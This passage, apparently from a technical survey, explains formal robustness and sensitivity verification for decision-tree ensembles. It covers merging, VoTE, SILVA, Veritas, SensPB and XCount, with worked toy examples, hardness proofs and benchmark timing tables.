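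Chen and colleagues varied the number of trees in robust ijcnn1 models from 20 to 100. Merging took far less time than MILP, and its running time grew more slowly as they added trees. They kept the group size fixed, which limits the work in each group but leaves more groups, and the sum bound ignores conflicts between them. In separate tests on two 20-tree models, increasing the group size and the number of levels brought the bound up to the exact value.

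### Other norms and other regions

Under norms other than L-infinity, perturbation balls are not boxes, so Wang and colleagues added a distance check to the algorithm. The check discards any clique whose shared box lies further than ε from the input, and takes O(d) time per clique.

In 2020, Wang and colleagues compared this version with MILP on five robustly trained models of 20 trees each, under L1 changes. They used groups of three and two levels, so the largest merged groups contained nine trees. On four datasets, both methods left the same share of test inputs misclassified or unproved. On the fifth, digits 2 and 6, the share was 8.8% with merging and 8.6% with MILP. Merging was about 2 to 8 times faster, but MILP needed less than 0.1 seconds per input. The results show that the bound can be tight under L1 changes, but the models were too small to test whether the method scales to hundreds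 of trees.

The original algorithm also works with any other box in place of the perturbation ball. Chen and colleagues used this to find pixels that can't affect the classification of a particular digit image. They let one pixel take any value from 0 to 1, kept the others fixed, and checked whether the prediction could change. Ordinary feature-importance scores describe the whole model and don't guarantee that a pixel can't affect a particular prediction. The test covers only one pixel at a time, so changing several "unimportant" pixels together might still alter the prediction.

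### Where merging stops

Merging two groups can produce as many boxes as the product of their box counts. When T = 2 and no conflicts rule out combinations, each level of merging squares the number of boxes per group.

| Level | Trees per group | Boxes per group, with 2 reachable leaves per tree | Boxes per group, with 4 reachable leaves per tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
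| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Conflicts reduce these numbers, sometimes greatly, but completing the final level still takes exponential time in the worst case. An ensemble of 200 trees would need eight levels.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, found that merging usually stalled after two or three levels. On ten inputs from the forest-cover data, with T = 2, two levels took 0.43 seconds on average and three levels took 11 seconds. With four levels, the program reached its 8 GiB memory limit without producing a result. A user with five seconds per input would have to use the two-level bound, since no setting takes an intermediate amount of time.

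Devos and colleagues used the original merging code as a baseline for Veritas, their own search algorithm. They trained new models with the same numbers of trees and depths as the 2019 experiments, but tuned the learning rates.

| Dataset | Bound ÷ r*, 2019 | Bound ÷ r*, 2021 | MILP time, 2021 | Merging time, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 9.31 s | 2.82 s |
| Forest cover | 0.79 | 0.57 | 37.3 s | 2.88 s |
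| Web spam | 0.66 | 0.69 | 36.2 s | 1.17 s |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 30.2 s | 4.26 s |
| Clothing images | 0.86 | 0.87 | 85.2 s | 0.25 s |
| HIGGS | 0.79 | 0.46 | 44 min | 2.87 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.66 s | 0.07 s |

On HIGGS, the merging bound was less than half the exact value, so the 2019 ratio of 0.79 is not a reliable guide to other models of the same size. Merging was still about 900 times faster than MILP on HIGGS, but only 7 times faster on digits 0 to 9. Its running time was also hard to predict, averaging 2.88 seconds on forest cover with a standard deviation of 32 seconds.

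Stopping MILP early is not a good substitute for merging. Devos and colleagues found that MILP's upper and lower bounds usually stayed far apart until just before the solver finished. Their MILP runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one when its lower bound reached 80% of its upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes.

Merging also can't produce an attack unless it reaches the final level. If it stops earlier with a zero or negative bound, the leaves that produce the bound may be incompatible, as in the four-tree example, so the verifier can only return "unknown". Most of the computation goes to combinations that don't affect the bound, because the verifier lists every overlapping set of leaves, including those with high scores.

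These weaknesses matter more when the permitted region is larger. In the first version of the same paper, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) generated 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets, with ensembles of 25 to 500 trees. The constraints left between 10% and nearly all of the leaves reachable, and each method had 30 seconds per problem. Merging narrowed the gap between its upper and lower bounds on the highest possible output to at most half the upper bound in only 3% to 11% of cases. A small perturbation ball usually excludes far more leaves, which makes merging more effective.

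In the 2021 comparison, Veritas gave tighter bounds than merging on all seven datasets and was faster on four. Merging is therefore no longer the strongest method of its kind, although it can still be the quickest way to get a rough bound. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) mentions it as part of a separate line of research on verification, and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) lists it among its references, but these citations are not evidence that it is still a standard baseline.

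## Verification by searching regions of the input space

Merging spends most of its time on leaf combinations that don't affect the answer. Another group of verifiers starts with the whole perturbation ball as a single box of inputs and computes bounds on the ensemble's score inside it. If the bounds show whether the prediction can change within the box, the verifier discards it. Otherwise it splits the box into smaller ones and computes bounds for each.

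### Bounding and splitting a box

For a box B, the lower limit on the score, low(B), is the sum of each tree's lowest leaf value, as in the previous section, but counting only leaves that B can reach. The upper limit, high(B), is the sum of each tree's highest reachable leaf value. Suppose the original label is positive. If low(B) is above zero, no input in B changes the prediction. If high(B) is zero or less, every input in B changes it.

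When neither holds, the verifier picks a tree and cuts B along its leaf boxes. Each piece then reaches only one leaf of that tree, and often fewer leaves of the other trees. Once the verifier has split by every tree, each piece reaches exactly one leaf per tree and the two limits are equal. The method is therefore sound and complete, but in the worst case it produces n^K pieces.

In the next example, three trees score a message at (0.50, 0.50).

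| Tree | Leaves and scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 if x₂ ≤ 0.45; +0.1 if 0.45 < x₂ ≤ 0.58; −1.2 if x₂ > 0.58 |
| 2 | −0.4 if x₁ ≤ 0.45; +0.5 if x₁ > 0.45 |
| 3 | +0.6 if x₁ ≤ 0.55; −0.3 if x₁ > 0.55 |

The message's score is 1.2. At a radius of 0.07, both features range from 0.43 to 0.57, so no input in this range reaches the leaf with −1.2. The search below splits by tree 1 first, then by tree 2.

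| Box | Lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| whole ball | −0.8 | split by tree 1 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.45 | −0.8 | split by tree 2 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.45, x₁ ≤ 0.45 | 0.1 | safe |
| x₂ ≤ 0.45, x₁ > 0.45 | 0.1 | safe |
| x₂ > 0.45 | −0.6 | split by tree 2 |
| x₂ > 0.45, x₁ ≤ 0.45 | 0.3 | safe |
| x₂ > 0.45, x₁ > 0.45 | 0.3 | safe |

The message is robust, and the proof takes seven boxes. Splitting by tree 2 first takes only three, because both halves of the ball then have a lower limit of 0.1. Trees 2 and 3 give their lowest outputs at incompatible values of x₁, so one split on x₁ rules out that combination. If the verifier splits by tree 1 first, it has to split on x₁ in each half.

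The limits also depend on how much information the verifier uses about the trees it has not yet split by. It could ignore them and list every valid combination, use each tree's worst leaf in the whole ball, or, as in the table above, recompute the worst leaf for each new box.

| Treatment of the remaining trees | Boxes, starting with tree 1 | Boxes, starting with tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ignored | 13 | 13 |
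| worst leaf in the whole ball | 9 | 7 |
| worst leaf in the current box | 7 | 3 |

### VoTE and depth-first search

John Törnblom of the aerospace company Saab and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani of Linköping University developed VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) for safety-critical software. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes a version that first tries one quick bound on the whole region. If that fails, it lists every valid leaf combination by searching the trees depth-first, abandoning a path as soon as its box of inputs is empty. At each split, it first follows the side that contains fewer points, which tends to expose empty boxes sooner. On forests trained to recognize digits, this rule was 4 to 11 times faster than always going left first or always going right first.

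Listing every combination is feasible only when there are few features or the region is small. In a vehicle-collision task with six features, the number of regions grew exponentially with the number of trees, but by a smaller factor with each added tree. The growth did not slow in this way for digit images, which have 784 pixels. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped a search of the whole input space after 72 hours, before it had finished, even though the ensemble had just five trees of depth 10. To test robustness on digits, they let only the pixels in a 5 × 5 window change at once.

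The collision experiments also show that training can affect verification time. The test set had 3,000 inputs, and each feature could change by up to 0.05. Verifying a forest of 25 trees of depth 20 took 42 minutes. After Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added noisy copies of the training data, verifying a forest of the same nominal size took almost 15 hours, although the share of robust inputs rose only from 29.6% to 32.7%. Many branches in the original forest had stopped well before the depth limit. The noisy data made them grow longer, which created more combinations to check.

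Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, set out the later algorithm, which recomputes the bound after every split:

1. Compute limits on the ensemble's output for the current box.
2. Pass the box and the limits to a property checker, which returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure".
3. If the result is "unsure", take the next tree, cut the box along its leaves, and repeat the procedure for each piece.
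4. Report success only if every piece passes.

VoTE takes the trees in the order they appear in the model file. The algorithm permits any order, so a user could put tree 2 first in the example above by rearranging the file. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani left the search for good orders to later work.

Because the property checker is separate from the search, VoTE can also verify properties other than robustness. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used it to check ten rules for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, which advises a pilot to turn left, turn right or do nothing. They trained 45 boosted models, each with 200 trees of depth 10, on data that satisfied every rule, but VoTE still found violations. One rule failed for 4 of the 40 models it applied to, and three others failed for the single model each applied to. Most checks took about a second per model, and the slowest took about ten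 minutes.

### SILVA and abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation analyses a program on a whole set of inputs at once. It replaces the set with a simpler description that contains it, so a proof for the description also holds for the set. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) applied this method to tree ensembles in a tool called SILVA. VoTE is based on the same theory, but SILVA's framework can also use descriptions other than boxes.

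In its standard form, SILVA represents a set of inputs as a hyper-rectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) explains how SILVA then stacks the trees to treat the forest as a single tree, the merged tree described earlier, which has up to n^K leaves. For 50 trees of depth 5, it could have 32⁵⁰ leaves, far too many to store, so a verifier can explore only the parts that the perturbation ball reaches.

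Boxes lose no information in the L-infinity norm because the ball and the leaf regions are all boxes. SILVA also lets each side of a box include or exclude its endpoint, so it can represent a condition such as x₁ > 0.45 exactly. SILVA is therefore a complete verifier, and it returns a concrete attack when an input is not robust. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) confirms that SILVA and VoTE are both complete for trees whose splits each test a single feature.

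In other norms, the smallest box around the ball also contains inputs outside the ball. The toy filter's L1 ball of radius 0.20 is a diamond, and the box around it has twice its area. A proof of robustness for the box also holds for the diamond, but an attack found in a corner of the box might exceed the permitted change. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) criticised SILVA for supporting only L-infinity attackers, which it considered a poor match for realistic threats.

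SILVA can also check individual fairness, which *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* defines as giving similar people the same prediction. This is the robustness condition with a set of similar people in place of the perturbation ball.

### Running out of time and running out of memory

In 2021 Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani compared VoTE with SILVA on the digit models that Ranzato and Zanella had trained. Each pixel could change by one grey level, and the tools had 60 seconds per image on one processor core. The times cover the whole test set of about 10,000 images.

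| Model | Trees | Depth | Time, SILVA | Time, VoTE | Peak memory, SILVA | Peak memory, VoTE | Unsolved, SILVA | Unsolved, VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 25 | 10 | 51 s | 21 s | 4.5 GB | 0.10 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Forest | 50 | 5 | 1,680 s | 1,234 s | 52.7 GB | 0.07 GB | 9 | 6 |
| Forest | 75 | 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51.3 GB | 0.07 GB | 91 | 84 |
| Boosted | 75 | 10 | 10 s | 8 s | 0.8 GB | 0.12 GB | 0 | 0 |
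| Boosted | 100 | 10 | 136 s | 83 s | 9.6 GB | 0.16 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted | 150 | 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 34.6 GB | 0.23 GB | 73 | 68 |

The tools took similar amounts of time, but SILVA needed up to several hundred times as much memory as VoTE. VoTE uses little memory because it searches depth-first. It finishes one box before starting the next, so it stores only the current path, which is at most K splits long. Its memory use therefore grows linearly with the number of trees, even when its running time grows exponentially. A search that keeps many unfinished boxes at once has no such linear bound, and SILVA's memory use suggests it works this way. When Calzavara and colleagues later ran SILVA with 100 GB of memory, it still left 168 digit images unresolved.

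A few difficult images account for most of the running time. With the 75-tree forest, the 84 images that VoTE failed to solve took about 5,000 of the 7,860 seconds, while the others took less than a third of a second each on average. Adding trees mainly increases the number of difficult images. When the number of boosted trees increased from 100 to 150, VoTE's total time rose about 80-fold and the number of unsolved images went from 0 to 68.

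Low memory use also makes it practical to run many searches in parallel. With 32 cores, VoTE verified the 75-tree forest in 296 seconds, 26.5 times faster than with one core, and used 0.10 GB of memory. It left 11 more images unsolved than with one core, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani attributed to interference between the cores.

SILVA did better in Ranzato and Zanella's earlier evaluation, but according to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, that evaluation compared the tools on different models with different time limits. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's comparison was better controlled, though they were testing their own tool, VoTE. Both evaluations used a very small radius. If VoTE reaches its time limit, it returns no partial result, because even one unchecked box could contain an attack.

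### Veritas and best-first search

Veritas, the search algorithm of Devos and colleagues, always works on the most threatening box first. It keeps a list of open boxes, ranked by a score with two parts,

f(B) = g(B) + h(B).

Here g(B) is the sum of the leaf scores already chosen, and h(B) is the sum of the worst reachable leaf score in each remaining tree. To find the lowest output, Veritas removes the box with the smallest f from the list, extends it with each compatible leaf of the next tree, and adds the new boxes to the list. To find the highest output, it reverses the signs.

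This is A*, a standard search algorithm from route planning, where g is the distance travelled and h is an optimistic estimate of the distance left. When Veritas is minimising, h can't be too high because the leaf that an input actually reaches is always among those considered. The first complete combination that Veritas removes from the list therefore gives the true minimum, because every other open box has an f at least as high.

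At a radius of 0.10, both features in the three-tree example range from 0.40 to 0.60, and the leaf with value −1.2 becomes reachable. Tree 1 splits the ball into three boxes.

| Box | f |
|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ 0.45 | −0.8 |
| 0.45 < x₂ ≤ 0.58 | −0.6 |
| x₂ > 0.58 | −1.9 |

Veritas opens the third box and splits it by tree 2. Both halves have a score of −1.0, which is lower than −0.8, so it continues with one of them. In the half where x₁ ≤ 0.45, only one leaf of tree 3 is reachable, so the score of −1.0 is exact and any input in that box, such as (0.45, 0.59), is an attack. Veritas never opens the other two boxes from the table. A depth-first search with VoTE's smaller-side-first rule would open the box x₂ ≤ 0.45 first and find no attack there.

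Best-first search has no such advantage when the input is robust. Both searches must then split every box with a lower limit of zero or less, regardless of which they search first, so at a radius of 0.07 they examine the same boxes for a given order of trees. Veritas must also store its list of open boxes, which can grow exponentially, although it never used more than 150 MiB in the 2021 experiments.

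Veritas can be stopped early and still give bounds on the ensemble's minimum. The smallest f in the list is a lower bound, which rises as the search continues. If it passes zero, the input is robust. The worst complete combination found so far gives an upper bound and an input that reaches it.

A* may take a long time to complete any combination, because boxes with few chosen leaves tend to have more optimistic estimates. Veritas therefore also runs a search that gives less weight to h. For a maximisation problem it uses

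f(B) = g(B) + w·h(B), with 0 < w < 1.

This favours boxes with more leaves already chosen. If no leaf score is negative, the true maximum is at most the output found divided by w. Adding a constant to each tree's scores can ensure that none are negative. With w = 0.8, if the search finds an input with an output of 4, the maximum is at most 5. Veritas can then raise w towards 1 without restarting the search.

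### Veritas on small perturbation balls

In 2021, Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on the seven boosted models whose merging results appear in the previous section. The table shows the average lower bound on r* as a share of the exact value.

| Dataset | Trees | Veritas bound ÷ r* | Merging bound ÷ r* | Veritas time | Speed relative to MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.33 s | 28 times faster |
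| Forest cover | 80 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.51 s | 74 times faster |
| Web spam | 100 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.34 s | 27 times faster |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 2.21 s | 14 times faster |
| Clothing images | 200 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 6.47 s | 13 times faster |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 1.45 s | 1,828 times faster |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.60 s | 2.4 times slower |

Veritas improved on merging most on HIGGS and forest cover, and only slightly on the image data. Its running times also varied much less between inputs. Merging was sometimes ahead at the very start of a search, because Veritas has to compare each new box with every leaf of every remaining tree to compute h.

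MILP was faster than Veritas on the largest model, which had 1,000 trees, and Devos and colleagues could not explain why. MILP took only 0.66 seconds on average, so this model was evidently easy to verify exactly despite its size.

A tighter bound on the score doesn't always give a better bound on r*, because the binary search depends only on whether the score bound is above or below zero at each radius. In the 2020 version of the paper, Devos and colleagues ran 1,260 binary searches on a digit model with trees of depth 5. Veritas's score bounds were tighter than merging's at every step, but its final bound on r* was better in only 15.5% of the searches and identical in the rest. Veritas also had the advantage of finding matching attacks, which proved its answer exact in 99% of cases.

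### Finding the maximum output of up to 400 trees

The 2020 version also includes a much harder test, finding the highest output an ensemble can produce over all possible inputs. Every leaf is reachable, so the verifier can't discard any before it starts. Devos and colleagues used boosted models with 50, 100, 200 and 400 trees and several depths, trained on data about forest cover, insurance claims (Allstate), Californian house prices and particle physics (HIGGS). Each run had 120 seconds and 4 GB of memory.

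On forest cover, Veritas's upper and lower bounds were closer together than merging's in every case, and Devos and colleagues reported the same pattern for the other three datasets. They considered the bounds usable even for the largest models. In two Allstate runs, however, Veritas did not complete any combination in time, so it gave no lower bound on the maximum. The results appear only as graphs, and the tighter bounds at 400 trees are not necessarily exact.

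Devos and colleagues also counted how often each method found the exact maximum in the randomly generated problems from the previous section. The table gives the percentage solved exactly out of 360 problems, with Veritas first and merging second.

| Trees | House prices | Forest cover | HIGGS | Allstate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 / 74 | 100 / 43 | 75 / 16 | 86 / 11 |
| 50 | 100 / 39 | 98 / 15 | 50 / 8 | 44 / 6 |
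| 100 | 99 / 27 | 81 / 10 | 25 / 6 | 14 / 4 |
| 200 | 87 / 18 | 46 / 8 | 14 / 7 | 10 / 5 |

With 200 trees, Veritas solved most of the house-price problems but only a tenth of the Allstate ones. The house-price dataset has 10 features and Allstate has 130, which may explain part of the difference, but HIGGS was almost as hard as Allstate with only 33. Tree depth mattered as much as the number of trees. On HIGGS, Veritas solved 78% of the problems with trees of depth 3 and 7.5% with trees of depth 8.

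Veritas still produced useful bounds for unsolved problems. The gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases on three of the datasets, and in 69% of cases on HIGGS. Merging produced a gap this small in at most 11% of cases on any dataset.

Because it searches for extreme outputs, Veritas can also reveal what a model has learned. Devos and colleagues used it to find the shots from outside the penalty area that a football model with 100 trees predicted were most likely to score. Some of these shots were from next to the corner flag. The training data contained 11 shots from within five metres of a corner, and 8 of them were goals. The people labelling the data had probably recorded kicks from there as crosses unless they went in or forced a save.

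### More than two classes

Most verifiers handle several classes by comparing them two at a time. For the ordinary robustness question, this gives the right answer. Let s_c(x) be the score of class c and y the correct label. The smallest lead of y over its strongest rival within the ball is

minₓ min_{c≠y} (s_y(x) − s_c(x)) = min_{c≠y} minₓ (s_y(x) − s_c(x)).

The order of two minimisations makes no difference, so a verifier can check each rival separately and take the worst result.

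A targeted attack has to produce one particular class t, so t must beat all the other classes at the same input. The attacker wants to maximise the smallest lead of t, and a maximum and a minimum can't always change places:

maxₓ min_{c≠t} (s_t(x) − s_c(x)) ≤ min_{c≠t} maxₓ (s_t(x) − s_c(x)).

*Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) uses a forest with three trees and three classes to prove that the pairwise method can fail here. For one input, classes 0, 1 and 2 receive 15, 6 and 18 votes, so class 0 beats class 1. For another, they receive 16, 20 and 8, so class 0 beats class 2. Each pairwise check therefore finds a solution, but no input makes class 0 beat both other classes.

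The multiclass extension of Veritas keeps separate limits for each class. For each box, it adds up the highest reachable scores for the target class across the trees, and the lowest reachable scores for each rival class. Subtracting the largest rival total from the target's total gives an upper limit on the target's lead. If this limit is zero or less, no input in the box can produce the target class, so the search can discard the box.

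Devos and colleagues tested both methods on about 136,000 targeted questions from seven datasets. The pairwise method was inconclusive when every pairwise check had a solution but none produced the target class. On six of the datasets, this happened for 7% to 30% of questions with boosted models and 9% to 27% with forests. On the seventh, a synthetic dataset with two features, the figures were 1.8% and 5.3% respectively. These results concern only targeted attacks, and a pairwise check that finds no solution still proves that the target class is out of reach. The paper's introduction therefore overstates the problem when it describes such results as incorrect answers to robustness checks.

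For boosted models, the new multi-class search took an average of 0.15 to 0.84 seconds per question on the six real datasets, compared with at most 0.02 seconds for all the pairwise checks together. A boosted model has a separate group of trees for each class, so a pairwise check involves only two groups, while the multi-class search involves all of them. In a forest, every tree votes on all the classes, and the two methods took similar times.

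Devos and colleagues kept these ensembles small to avoid timeouts. Most had between 5 and 40 trees, or 5 to 20 per class for boosted models. The largest, a boosted model for recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet, had 520 trees of depth 5 and needed only 0.15 seconds per question at a radius of 0.05.

Even fast searches can take a long time in total when a developer has to verify thousands of inputs. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, by Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, addresses the time spent solving many similar attack problems from scratch. Faster attacks can help a verifier identify vulnerable inputs sooner, but a robust input still needs a proof that covers the whole ball around it.

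## Verifying robustness over the whole input space

A verified robustness score covers the inputs in a test set and the small balls around them, but a lender may want a guarantee that covers every possible applicant. Devos and colleagues note that merging considers only the neighbourhood of one example. This restriction lets merging and the other per-input methods discard most leaves. Without a fixed input there is no ball, so the verifier has to consider every leaf of every tree.

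Ordinary robustness is too much to ask of every input. Unless a model gives all inputs the same label, some threshold separates two labels, and inputs just on either side of it are almost identical. If a university admits applicants above a certain grade, two of them with nearly equal grades will get different decisions. Verifiers therefore check narrower properties. These compare two or more unknown inputs, so the verifier needs a copy of the ensemble for each. (Finding an ensemble's highest possible output also covers the whole space, but needs only one copy.)

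### Sensitivity to chosen features

An ensemble is sensitive to a set of features F if two inputs that differ only in F receive different labels. The features in F can change by any amount. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, also require a gap p, so that the model gives one input a probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. Boosted models usually convert a total score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). One score must then be at least δ and the other at most −δ, where

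δ = ln((0.5 + p)/(0.5 − p)).

For p = 0.15, δ is about 0.62. The next table gives the toy spam filter's score in each of its nine rectangles.

| | x₂ ≤ 0.35 | 0.35 < x₂ ≤ 0.70 | x₂ > 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.30 | −1.5 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| 0.30 < x₁ ≤ 0.50 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| x₁ > 0.50 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

The filter is sensitive to x₂ with a gap of 0.15 because changing x₂ alone can move the score from −0.9 to +0.9 in the middle row. The label also changes in the top row, but the score of +0.3 is too close to zero to meet the gap.

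If F contains a protected attribute such as sex, a sensitive pair is two people who differ only in that attribute and get different decisions. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the absence of such pairs is one of many competing definitions of fairness.

Unlike a per-input proof, a proof that a model is not sensitive to a feature holds for all inputs and for changes of any size to that feature. But it doesn't cover small changes to other features. Putting every feature into F doesn't solve this, because any model that confidently predicts each label for at least one input then counts as sensitive.

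### Hard even for stumps

Checking sensitivity takes polynomial time for one tree, but Ahmad and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete for ensembles, even when F contains a single feature and the trees have depth 3. Like Kantchelian and colleagues, they turn each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a small tree, so that the label is positive only if every clause holds. They add one clause that contains only a new variable v. The label is always negative when v is false, so switching v to true can change it only if some choice of the other variables satisfies the original formula. By the same construction, deciding whether two ensembles ever disagree is NP-hard.

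Ahmad and colleagues also remark that the problem stays NP-hard if the number of trees is fixed and only their depth grows. If the size of the problem includes the number of leaves, this can't be right unless P = NP, because two inputs can reach at most n²ᴷ pairs of leaf combinations, which is polynomial in n for fixed K.

Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, again used the subset-sum problem to extend the hardness result to stumps, which are easy to verify around a known input in the L-infinity norm. For the numbers {3, 5, 8} and the target 11, each number gets a yes/no feature and a stump that outputs either the number or 0. Another stump, on the feature being tested, outputs −11.5 or −10.5. If the selected numbers add up to 11, the total is −0.5 or +0.5, so the tested feature decides the label. For any other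 sum, changing the tested feature doesn't change the sign of the total.

The difficulty comes from the features outside F. Their values are the same in both inputs but aren't given in advance, so the verifier has to find values that bring the total close enough to the cut-off. Varshney and colleagues showed that verifying stumps becomes easy again when only a few features lie outside F. The verifier can then try every combination of intervals for those features and compute the lowest and highest contribution of each feature in F separately.

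### Encoding two copies

Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, translates the question into pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are arithmetic constraints on variables that can only be 0 or 1. As in the MILP encoding, each threshold has a variable that records which side of it an input lies on. Here there are two, one for each input. The constraints are:

- For features outside F, the two inputs have equal threshold variables.
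- In each copy, the root of every tree is visited, and a visited node passes the visit to the child that its test selects.
- Each copy visits exactly one leaf per tree.
- The first copy's leaf scores add up to at least δ, and the second copy's to at most −δ.

The solver works only with whole numbers, so SensPB multiplies the leaf scores by a precision factor α and rounds them in the direction that makes a sensitive pair easier to find. If the solver finds no solution, this proves that the model is not sensitive. If it finds one, each score may differ from its target by up to (K + 1)/α. The experiments use α = 10K, which limits the error to about 0.1, so at a gap of 0.15 the two inputs still have different labels.

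The table shows average times for testing one feature at a time with a gap of 0.15, on a 20-core machine with a one-hour limit. The SMT column shows times for Ahmad and colleagues' own implementation of an earlier encoding.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Features | SensPB | SMT | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| RNA sequences | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8.3 s | 106 s | 346 s |
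| Digits, two classes | 50 | 6 | 784 | 15 s | timeout | timeout |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 8 | 23 | 331 s | timeout | out of memory |
| HIGGS | 100 | 8 | 28 | 1,188 s | timeout | timeout |
| Synthetic data | 200 | 6 | 10 | 16 s | timeout | not tested |

The 200-tree model took far less time than the 60-tree ijcnn1 model, whose trees were deeper and used more features. On ijcnn1 and HIGGS, SensPB ran out of time for at least one feature. By comparison, in 2019 MILP took about five seconds per input to find r* for a standard 60-tree ijcnn1 model.

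The comparison with Veritas is somewhat uneven, because Ahmad and colleagues had it search for the largest possible difference between the two outputs, while SensPB only had to find a difference above the gap. When they stopped Veritas after SensPB's running time and used the best difference it had found, it did no better than SensPB on any of the eight RNA features. After an hour, it matched or beat SensPB on three of them.

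The required gap also affects the running time. On ijcnn1, raising p from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the time from 17 seconds to 18 minutes, perhaps because such large differences are rare and so harder to find or rule out.

The models were sensitive to every feature tested on RNA sequences, ijcnn1 and HIGGS, but to none of the ten pixels tested on digits. One sensitive pair is enough for a positive result, even if the inputs are unrealistic. Varshney and colleagues illustrate this with two digit images that are both meaningless blobs, though a model labels one as 3 and the other as 8.

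Their tool, SViM, looks for more realistic pairs by either favouring feature values that are common in the data or excluding regions where data are sparse. The first approach multiplies the features' separate frequencies, so it can still favour a combination of common values that never occur together. Varshney and colleagues returned to MILP because pseudo-Boolean encodings are hard to combine with such objectives. The MILP encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues was slower than SensPB until Varshney's group optimised it. They report that SViM is about ten times faster than earlier methods, handles several classes, and can verify ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8.

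### Counting sensitive regions with decision diagrams

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a model with one sensitive pair from a model with millions. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* therefore counts sensitive regions, where a region is one cell of the grid formed by all the thresholds. A region is sensitive if changing only the features in F, across at most d thresholds, leads to a region whose score differs by more than G, even if the label stays the same.

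In the toy filter with F = {x₂}, d = 1 and G = 0.7, crossing the threshold at 0.35 changes the score by 0.8 in every row, which makes six regions sensitive. Crossing the threshold at 0.70 changes the score by 1.0 in the top two rows, which makes four regions sensitive. Two regions appear in both groups, so eight of the nine regions are sensitive.

The method represents each tree as a decision diagram, a graph of yes/no tests that come in the same order along every path. Each path ends at a value, and the graph stores identical parts only once. In an algebraic decision diagram the values are numbers, so a program can add or subtract two diagrams to produce another. Adding the diagrams of all the trees gives one for the whole ensemble, but with many or deep trees this diagram becomes too large for memory.

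The tool, XCount, avoids building that diagram by splitting the problem:

1. List all ordered pairs of settings for the features in F that are at most d thresholds apart. Each ordered pair is a separate subproblem. The toy example has four, because a change to x₂ can cross each of its two thresholds in either direction.
2. For each pair, make two copies of every tree and remove the branches that each setting rules out.
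3. Subtract one copy of each tree from the other, then add up the differences. Trees that don't test a feature in F cancel out.
4. Replace every difference above G with 1 and all others with 0. The paths that end in 1 give the sensitive regions for that pair.
5. Combine the results by random sampling. Before adding regions from a new subproblem, remove any regions in the sample that also belong to it, so that no region counts twice.

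When the sample gets too large, XCount discards about half of it and halves the sampling rate. The final estimate is the sample size divided by the rate. A sample of about 6,600 regions is enough for a 90% chance that the estimate is within 10% of the true count, however many regions the ensemble has. In tests against exact counts, 99% of the estimates were within 10%.

The experiments used 3,194 problems from ten datasets, with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

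| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Ganak (exact general-purpose counter) | 721 |
| ApproxMC (approximate general-purpose counter) | 579 |
| One diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |

XCount solved fewer than half the problems with more than 400 thresholds. An ensemble of 58 full trees of depth 3, or seven of depth 6, has more than 400 thresholds if none repeat. On 509 census problems, XCount solved 345 when it subtracted before adding the trees, but only 197 when it added the trees first.

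*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* suggests that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But the method weights every cell equally, regardless of its size or how many applicants it contains, so 1% of cells may contain much more or less than 1% of applicants. Adding trees creates new cells, which makes raw counts hard to compare between models. The study therefore divided the input space by the thresholds of all four models when it tested whether a stronger penalty on leaf scores during training reduces sensitivity. The number of sensitive cells tended to fall as the penalty increased, while accuracy stayed at about 86%.

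### Glitches

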